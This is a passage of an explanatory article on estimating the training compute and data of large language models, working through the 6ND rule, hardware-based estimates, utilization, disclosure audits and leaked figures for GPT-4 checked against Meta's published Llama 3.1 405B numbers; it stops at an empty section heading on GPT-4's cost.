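# Estimating the training compute and data of GPT-4 and Llama-scale models, and using them as reference points

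## What training compute and training data are, and who reports them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in the training run that produces an AI model. Training data is the material the model learns from, which for a language model is mostly text. These are the two main inputs to systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions or write code. In 2024, Meta published the amounts of both for its largest Llama 3.1 model. OpenAI has never published either amount for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so all the numbers in circulation for that model are estimates.

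### FLOP, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. It is a total amount, unlike the FLOP per second that chip makers quote, which is a speed. Some papers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest models of 2023 and 2024 took on the order of 10^25 FLOP to train. At that scale, researchers mostly compare models by factors of ten.

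Chips run below their advertised peak speed during training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the main public database of AI models, estimates it at roughly 30 to 50% for large runs.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters. A dense model uses every parameter to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The parameters it uses for any one piece, called active parameters, may be a small part of the total.

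A token is a word or part of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a web dataset of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio varies with the language and the software that splits the text.

A token count can refer to unique tokens or tokens seen. Unique tokens are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. Tokens seen are all the tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. A developer who runs through 5 trillion unique tokens twice trains on 10 trillion tokens seen. Compute depends on tokens seen, since a second pass takes as much compute as the first. Estimating how much text the industry has left to use requires the unique count. Developers often announce a token count without making clear which kind they mean.

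### The 6ND rule

Most estimates of training compute rest on a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues set out. Nearly all the work in a transformer, the type of network behind both GPT-4 and Llama, is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass the model turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter so as to shrink the error. Here every layer does two multiplications of the same size, one to find the correction to its own parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before it. That makes 4 FLOP per parameter, and 6 for the two passes together. With N active parameters and D tokens seen, training compute C is

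C ≈ 6ND

Two DeepMind models can be used to check the rule. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The rule gives 5.04 × 10^23, an eighth too low. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.88 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, about 2% too high. Errors of this size hardly matter when estimates for a secret model differ by factors of two or ten.

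The largest piece of computation the rule omits is part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, this omitted part is a fraction n/(12d) of the forward pass, where n is the number of tokens the model processes at once and d is the width of the network. For a network as wide as Chinchilla (d = 8,192), the fraction is 1% when n is 1,024 and 8% when n is 8,192. It keeps growing with n, so the rule undercounts compute for training on very long texts.

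Using the wrong parameter count, N, causes a far larger error. Training a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count gives ten times that. For looped transformers, which run the same block of parameters several times per token, the estimate can instead be too low. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of such models, still counts 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward per parameter, but multiplies each by the number of loops in that direction, because the parameter count alone no longer determines the compute per token.

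### Compute-optimal training

For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra compute should go mostly into size: with ten times the budget, a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues reopened the question by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They approached it in three ways. First they followed the loss, a measure of prediction error, through many training runs and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size at which the loss bottomed out. Last, they fitted a formula to all the results:

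L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Minimizing L while holding 6ND constant gives the best split of compute between model size and data.

All three methods imply that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. The best model size grows as C to the power 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 in the earlier study. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the steps over a training run. The earlier study used the same schedule for every run, which made training on little data look worse than it is.

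"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" projects that the best use of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a model with 1 trillion. Chinchilla was trained at exactly this ratio and scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60% for Gopher, a model four times its size. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so at this ratio you can calculate both model size and token count from compute alone. For example, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

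That calculation gives the best use of the compute, but developers often use it differently. GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models well past the compute-optimal point, because a small model trained for longer performs better than a compute-optimal one that costs the same to run. Applying the ratio to a model of unknown size therefore means guessing that its developer chose to follow it.

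### What OpenAI withheld and Meta published

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on data that included public text, such as text from the internet, and licensed text, then fine-tuned with human feedback. It does not disclose the model's size, the hardware, the training compute or how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models as its reasons.

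The same document contains two charts with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance in advance, so it fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But both charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't convert it to FLOP.

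The charts do little to narrow estimates of GPT-4's size and training data, as one early attempt shows. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey from the same month, assumed that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues held for GPT-4 and estimated about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, such a model would need 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 75 times what Meta reported a year later for its largest Llama. The estimate has fewer than two tokens per parameter because those older scaling laws favor larger models over more data.

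OpenAI was more open about GPT-3, on which it published a long research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the decline in disclosure from that paper, through the GPT-4 report, to the scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages that document the GPT-5 models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the company's page in a May 2024 transparency index, still listed the size of GPT-4's training data as "Not disclosed".

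*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper on Llama 3, reports that the largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, so all the parameters are active for every token. Because the parameter count, token count and compute are all public, the model is a good test case for methods that researchers then apply to GPT-4.

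### Disclosure across the industry

Meta's openness about Llama 3.1 did not start a trend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was 40 points, down from 58 the year before, and training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Meta's score fell by 29 points. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The average fell partly because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies between editions, but omissions like AI21's are a real loss of information.

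*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) audits individual models instead of companies. It applies the index's 24 indicators on pretraining (the main stage of training, before any fine-tuning) to 41 releases from 17 model families. For 27 of these, the developer had published the parameters but little of the data or code behind them. The other 14 were open enough for outsiders to reproduce much of the work. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documentation, and both researchers then checked every score against the sources. The second checker worked from the first one's records, so the study has no independent measure of how reliable the scoring is.

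The average release met 8.9 of the 24 requirements: 5.2 in the first group and 16.1 in the second. The researchers also compared each release with its predecessor in the same family, 24 comparisons in all. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's slid from 6 to 3 over six releases, while Llama's went from 10 to 6 and back up to 8. For anyone estimating compute and data, these are the indicators that matter most:

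| Disclosed for pretraining | Parameters released (27) | Reproducible (14) | All (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Compute of the final run | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Duration of the final run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Languages in the data | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Subject areas in the data | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The figure of 2 out of 41 for compute understates how much developers disclose. To get credit on the index, a developer must report a number and explain how it was measured or estimated. Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1 no credit because Meta reported the FLOP without that explanation. Even when a developer reports no compute figure, outsiders can often estimate it with the 6ND rule. They can count the parameters (N) of any released model, and they can use the developer's figure for data size (D) if it means tokens seen in training. Neither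 the audit nor the 6ND rule helps with GPT-4, because the audit covers no closed models, and both N and D are usually missing for those models.

### Why outsiders want the numbers

The broadest argument for publishing compute is that it would help show what drives AI progress. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an Our World in Data article, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) distinguish between using more compute and getting better at designing and training models, which they call know-how. More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections that take years to build, so progress that depends on it could slow down, while know-how has no such bottleneck. They compare this to the early Industrial Revolution, when people could not tell how far growth would go without knowing whether it came from longer hours or better machines. They propose requiring AI companies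 to publish the compute behind each model, a number the companies already have.

The gaps are largest for frontier models. In a companion post, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) notes that half the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because nobody can produce even a rough estimate. On a timeline of the leading models, none of the figures come from the developers, and almost every model of the past year has no estimate.

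Publication would settle only part of the question. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that developers train many versions of a model and may release only the last, so the compute of the final run understates the compute used to develop the model. Some of the know-how presumably comes from the unreleased runs, which makes the two causes harder to separate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company allocates its compute, which would help, though this is a different quantity from the FLOP used to train one model. Kevin Lacker, commenting under Ritchie's post, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an old chip is worth less than one on a new chip.

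Forecasters who fit growth rates to past models need a compute figure for each one. Forecasting the supply of text requires token counts. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would take 216 trillion tokens, about 14 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute. Regulators may receive the true figure, but everyone else has to judge from an estimate whether a model is above the threshold.

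People use Epoch AI's database for nearly all of these purposes. Epoch uses the developer's own compute figure where there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, then to estimate from chips and training time. When those details are scarce, it can infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers, which addresses the first half of Lacker's objection but not the second. Our World in Data warns, in the notes to a chart built on this data, that models from secretive developers may be missing.

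Each entry has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the recorded value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Taken literally, "Speculative" allows a range whose top is nearly a thousand times its bottom. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

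## Two direct ways to calculate compute, checked on Llama 3.1 405B

A developer that keeps its compute figure secret may still reveal enough about a training run for outsiders to calculate it. There are two direct ways to do so. Counting applies the 6ND rule to the model and its data:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens seen

The hardware method starts from the chips. It works out how many operations they could have performed in the time available, then takes the share they achieved:

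compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

The formulas share no inputs, so anyone with the inputs for both can check one result against the other. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide to both methods, did this for a few models and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The guide recommends counting where possible and using the hardware method as a sanity check, because utilization is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, prefers counting for the same reason.

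### What counting requires

For a released model, the token count is the only input that outsiders have to take on trust. But the largest error comes from using total instead of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives the correct count of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would make DeepSeek-V3 look like a larger training run than Llama 3.1 405B.

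Checking the count against the hardware reveals this error. DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100. To reach 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to perform about 6.2 × 10^15 operations per second, six times the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The correct count implies 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 35% of that peak, which is typical.

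A count can also be too low because the token figure leaves out a stage of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP under the 6ND rule. Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on about 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for the GB200, the chip's predecessor. If the GB300 is about as fast, this stage would have used as much compute as pretraining at a utilization of only 5%. Even with a token count, the 6ND rule would fit this stage poorly, since much of the work is generating attempts, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

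The factor of 6 is also less exact for small models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts 5.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, while the rule gives 4.8 × 10^10. The paper's count is higher because it includes the attention operations that the rule omits. It also excludes the embedding table, where the model only looks up the numbers that represent each token, but at this size that correction is much smaller.

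### What the hardware method requires

The hardware method needs the chip-time, the type of chip, the number format and the utilization. Typically, some of these have to be guessed. For Image GPT, a 2020 model, OpenAI said only that training took roughly 2,500 days of compute on V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI guessed the other two inputs, assuming 30% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and the utilization gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

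Chip-time is the most reliable input when the developer reports it directly, as OpenAI did here. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run is less reliable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips in one configuration and 16,384 in others, so using the larger number for the whole run overstates the chip-time. The length of the run also includes hours when chips sat idle after a failure.

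A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits it uses to store each value and how it arranges them. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but values less precise. The H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8, but only 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If the developer doesn't name the format, Epoch's guide suggests judging by the year and the developer. Few people trained in 16 bits before 2019, but large companies have since had the engineers and the financial motive to do so.

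Another mistake is to copy the H100's BF16 speed from NVIDIA's product page, which doubles the compute estimate. The page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) also marks the chip's highest speeds with an asterisk, and a footnote explains that they apply "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications when some of the numbers in a fixed pattern are zero, but ordinary training can't use it.

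Choosing the wrong format can cause a smaller error than the peak speeds suggest. When NVIDIA ran short training tests of Llama 3.1 405B on 576 H100s, FP8 processed only 1.6 times as many tokens per second as BF16, although FP8's peak speed is twice as high, so utilization fell from 55% to 44%. A utilization figure therefore only makes sense alongside the peak used to calculate it. The FP4 study, for example, measures its 4-bit runs against the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilization can exceed 100%.

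Utilization itself is the hardest input to guess. Epoch takes 30 to 50% as the usual range for large runs, but reported values stray outside it:

| Model or test | Utilization |
|---|---|
| Beam, including warm-up after restarts | 18% |
| Beam, in steady running | 21% |
| GPT-3 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's run on 16,384 H100s | 38–41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's test on 2,304 H100s | 54% |
| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% |

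The two Llama rows are for the same model, chip and number format. NVIDIA tuned a short test on a smaller cluster, while Meta ran seven times as many chips together for months. Beam falls well below the usual range, and an outsider who assumed 40% for it would have estimated more than twice its actual compute.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to apply both methods. Counting is a single multiplication:

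6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This rounds to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported. The match is so close that Meta probably used the same rule. If so, the agreement confirms the inputs but is only weak evidence that the rule is accurate. The chip-hours are a better test because they measure how long the machines ran.

The model card from Meta, the fact sheet that accompanies the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B version. Meta trained in BF16, so the relevant peak is 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed the chips would have performed

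30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

Dividing the counted 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP by this ceiling gives a utilization of 34.5%. Someone who knew the GPU-hours but not the token count would have assumed the usual utilization of 30 to 50% and estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That range contains the counted figure, near its lower end.

These details are easy to misread even though they are published. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, assigned 39.3 million GPU-hours to the 405B model, but that is Meta's total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. It also reported that pretraining took over 54 days, which in Meta's paper is the length of a period over which the company analyzed interruptions. The 405B model's 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days on 16,384 chips. The article also gave a token count of 16.55 trillion, which is what Meta's scaling law suggested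 for a slightly smaller model, not what Meta used. Using that number in the 6ND rule makes the compute estimate 6% too high.

The next table shows how much such choices affect the hardware method's estimate. Every row uses 40% utilization unless it gives another value.

| Inputs | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with counting |
|---|---|---|
| 30.84 million hours, 989 trillion per second | 4.4 × 10^25 | 16% higher |
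| The same, with utilization of 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 13% lower |
| The same, with utilization of 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 45% higher |
| Hours for all three model sizes | 5.6 × 10^25 | 48% higher |
| 16,384 chips for 54 days | 3.0 × 10^25 | 20% lower |
| Peak speed with sparsity | 8.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 times as high |

Only the sparsity mistake more than doubles the result. Errors can also cancel. Someone who used the GPU-hours for all three model sizes and assumed 27% utilization would have got almost exactly the right answer.

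### Why the implied utilization is below the reported one

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilization of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training. With 8,192-token sequences on 16,384 chips, utilization was 41%. Applying 41% to all the chip-hours gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% more than the count. Two causes can explain most or all of the difference.

One is that Meta's utilization figure counts more operations per token than the 6ND rule does. Meta follows a definition that Google introduced with its PaLM model. As *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) sets it out, the operations per token are

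6N + 12LHQT

The second term is the attention work that 6ND ignores. It is proportional to the number of layers L, the number of attention heads per layer H (each head relates tokens to one another separately from the others), the head size Q and the sequence length T. For Llama 3.1 405B, L is 126, H times Q is 16,384 and T is 8,192 for most of the training, so the term adds 2.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token to the 2.43 × 10^12 from the parameters, or 8%. NVIDIA's layer-by-layer count for the same model is 9% above 6N. With attention included, the run took about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilization rises to between 37 and 38%.

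The figure of 4.1 × 10^25 overstates the operations strictly necessary at this sequence length, because the definition counts a comparison between each token and every token in the sequence, while Llama compares each token only with earlier ones. The necessary number therefore lies between the two counts.

The other cause is downtime. Developers measure utilization while training is running, but chip-hours normally include the time lost to failures and restarts. During the 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta planned 47 of these and traced most of the others to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A single chip failure could force the entire job to restart. Even so, Meta kept effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, above 90%. Multiplying 41% by 0.9 gives 37%, about what the fuller count implies.

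The implied utilization could be above 38% for two reasons. First, Meta describes pretraining on 15.6 trillion tokens with sequences of 8,192, followed by a stage of about 800 billion tokens in which it lengthened the sequences in steps to 131,072. If the 800 billion are in addition to the 15.6 trillion, the 6ND count rises by 5%. Attention would add more, because at the full length it takes more compute than all the parameters. Second, the reported GPU hours may include fine-tuning, which would mean fewer went into pretraining. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, which reproduces the model card, defines the hours as the total GPU time "required for training each model". Utilization above 38% could still fit Meta's figures if effective training time was well over 90%.

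### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch AI uses three confidence labels for this kind of uncertainty: "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) and "Speculative" (within a factor of 31). The label depends on which inputs someone had to assume and how far off those assumptions could be. A figure is Confident if the developer reports it or if it follows from reported inputs without guesswork. A hardware estimate missing only utilization is also Confident, because utilization is usually between 30 and 50%, and those two values differ by less than a factor of two. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is Likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, which could change the compute by a factor of four. An estimate is usually Speculative when both the training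 time and the hardware are educated guesses.

The levels are too coarse to distinguish a published figure from a reasonable hardware estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a factor of 3 allows anything from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and every mistaken estimate in the table above falls inside that range. To reach the upper end, the chips would have had to run at full speed for the entire reported time. When a developer publishes a model's inputs, the real uncertainty is much smaller than a factor of 3.

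Each database entry also has a single label for training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. Suppose a developer publishes a model's compute and parameter count, but Epoch has to guess the dataset size to within a factor of ten. The entry is then only Likely, although the compute is known exactly. Blank fields don't count, so deleting the guess would raise the label to Confident. A researcher who studies compute using only Confident entries may therefore discard good compute figures because another field is uncertain.

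The names of the levels also vary. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP uses "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative". It rates the Llama 3.1 405B estimate High-precision, based on the model's parameter and token counts. It rates the GPT-4 estimate Low-precision, although the database documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative estimate.

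## GPT-4's training compute, reconstructed from leaks

The usual figure for GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over half of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the evidence for it comes from one article about how OpenAI built the model, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published it four months after GPT-4's release. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the details from "many sources".

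The article was for paying subscribers, and its contents spread through a Twitter thread by a user called Yampeleg. The thread has since disappeared, but Thompson (2023), who runs a website on large AI models, kept a copy. These are its main claims about training:

| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | about 25,000 NVIDIA A100s |
| Length of the run | 90–100 days |
| Utilization | 32–36% |
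| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Tokens seen | about 13 trillion |
| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cost at $1 per chip-hour | about $63 million |

The leaked design has 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, plus 55 billion parameters that every token uses, for a total of about 1.83 trillion. Each token passes through two experts, so the active parameters are 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion, which the thread rounds to 280 billion.

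The thread is a secondhand summary that mixes reported facts with the poster's own guesses, such as a theory that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand. It also contains a unit error: it lists the compute needed to produce one token as 560 teraFLOP, but 280 billion active parameters require 560 billion operations, or 0.56 teraFLOP. Thompson's one-line summary of the thread changes 16 experts of 111 billion parameters to 15 of 120 billion. Neither error affects the compute estimate, but a similar error in the chip or token count would, and readers could not easily spot it.

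### Two calculations from one leak

The leaked figures are enough for both of the direct methods. For the hardware method, the peak speed of an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion operations per second, according to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. The shortest run at the lowest utilization gives

25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.32 = 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

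and 100 days at 36% gives 2.4 × 10^25. Counting gives a result between the two:

6 × 280 × 10^9 × 13 × 10^12 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

For Llama 3.1 405B, this kind of agreement was evidence for the compute estimate, because Meta recorded the chip-hours separately from the tokens. For GPT-4, all the inputs come from the same article, so their agreement shows only that the account is consistent. That rules out some mistakes. If SemiAnalysis had confused total with active parameters, or if the poster had dropped a digit from the token count, the two results would differ several-fold. But the account could still be false, because the results would agree just as well if the sources were wrong about the model and SemiAnalysis calculated the missing figures.

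SemiAnalysis appears to have calculated at least one of the inputs. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.07 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10^25 in 100 days. Dividing the counted 2.18 × 10^25 by these totals gives 36.0% and 32.4%, the two ends of the leaked utilization range. A utilization that OpenAI had measured would be unlikely to match so closely. If SemiAnalysis got its range by this division, the hardware method only reproduces the count and cannot check it. The spread from 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 would also be meaningless, because the lower utilization belongs with the longer run.

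The figures also pass a weaker check, since the chips, days and operation count together imply a believable utilization of about a third. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, using Meta's published figures, gave 34.5%. The thread calls GPT-4's utilization "extremely low" and attributes this partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. But GPT-4's utilization looks ordinary next to Llama's, which also includes downtime.

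A large error would have shown up in this check. Training on 30 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion would have required 75 to 83% utilization from the same chips, well above the limit of about 60% that SemiAnalysis gave in January 2023 for A100s training large language models. At that limit, 25,000 A100s could have performed 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Compute estimates much higher than that are therefore inconsistent with the leaked hardware and duration.

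The leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP probably also leaves out a stage of training, since it matches the compute for the 13 trillion tokens alone. According to the thread, after training the model on text, OpenAI trained it on about 2 trillion more tokens so that it could handle images. By the 6ND rule, this second stage adds 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 15%, before counting the parameters of the separate image encoder.

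### The same compute from fewer chips

A year later, SemiAnalysis changed the chip count. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) again gives 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, but on about 20,000 A100s. The new count is probably not a typing error, since the article also gives the cluster's peak speed as 6.28 × 10^18 operations per second, which is the peak of 20,128 A100s.

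With a fifth fewer chips, the same compute requires a utilization of 40 to 44%, or about 42% for a run of 95 days. Keeping the original 32 to 36% would lower the compute to between 1.6 and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Patel and Nishball do neither calculation and give no reason for the new number. They may have had better information about the cluster or rounded differently.

A utilization of 42% is possible. Patel and Nishball report that AI labs reach about 40% in 16-bit training of trillion-parameter models on H100s. But 42% fits badly with the original account of a run with many failures, and it is higher than Meta achieved over its whole Llama 3.1 405B run on newer chips. So the chip count, the length of the run or the compute is probably somewhat off. The compute figure stayed at 2.15 × 10^25 when the reported hardware changed, which is further evidence that SemiAnalysis calculated it from parameter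 and token counts.

### Guesses and rumors from before July 2023

Estimates made before the leak are independent of it, but they vary too much to confirm it. The March 2023 survey that applied older scaling laws to GPT-4 implied 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 135 times the leaked figure. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a pre-release forecast, started from the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for GPT-3. Its plan was to estimate GPT-4's compute, find the best model size and amount of data for that compute, and then predict the loss. Such an estimate depends mainly on how much growth the forecaster assumes. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3, which would mean 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The leaked figure of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP is 68 times GPT-3's compute.

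An early forum calculation came much closer. It assumed 25,000 A100s running for 90 days at 50% utilization, which gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The remaining difference in compute comes almost entirely from the assumed utilization. The commenter credited the chip count to a JP Morgan note. If the bank had its own information, the note supports the leaked count, but the bank may equally have picked up a rumor that later reached SemiAnalysis.

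In June 2023, a month before the leak, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). That makes 1.76 trillion parameters, nearly the same total as in the leak. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people pass such information around in private.

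Hotz's version supports the leaked total parameter count but not the leaked compute, which depends on the active parameters. If each token went through two experts of 220 billion parameters, at least 440 billion would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 1.5 times the leaked figure. Chintala's reply also weakens the case that the two accounts are independent, because Hotz and the July article's sources could have heard the same gossip. A March 2023 article on the news site Semafor, which Thompson cites, gives a different total of 1 trillion parameters. Semafor spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history.

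Hotz published his own compute figure in August 2023, in the blog post *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023). He wrote that GPT-4 took 25,000 A100s about 90 days, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This implies a utilization of 49%, well above the leaked range. The post appeared a month after the leak and gives no source for the number of chips or days, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

### NVIDIA's keynote

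NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seemed to confirm the size of GPT-4 at a company event in March 2024. AIwire (2024) reported him saying that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and took several trillion tokens to train. NVIDIA made the chips used to train GPT-4, so it could plausibly know.

Other coverage makes the confirmation less clear. The presentation labeled the model "GPT-MoE 1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture of experts. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* treats the link to GPT-4 as a guess that many viewers made, and cites the SemiAnalysis leak to support it. But viewers recognized the model because its size matched the leak, so the match can't also confirm the leak. The 1.8 trillion figure had also been public for eight months by the time of the keynote, so NVIDIA could have taken it from the press.

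Huang also said that training a model with trillions of parameters on trillions of tokens would take "30 billion quadrillion" operations, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. That is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 40% above the leaked figure. He used it to show that a chip running at 10^15 operations per second would need about 1,000 years to train such a model.

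This is weaker evidence about GPT-4 than it looks, because the 6ND rule gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP both for 280 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens and for a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens. The second pair matches "several trillion tokens" better. Huang may have multiplied the total parameters by a rough token count to show the scale of the problem, in which case the result is close to the leaked compute by coincidence.

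### What GPT-4 cost

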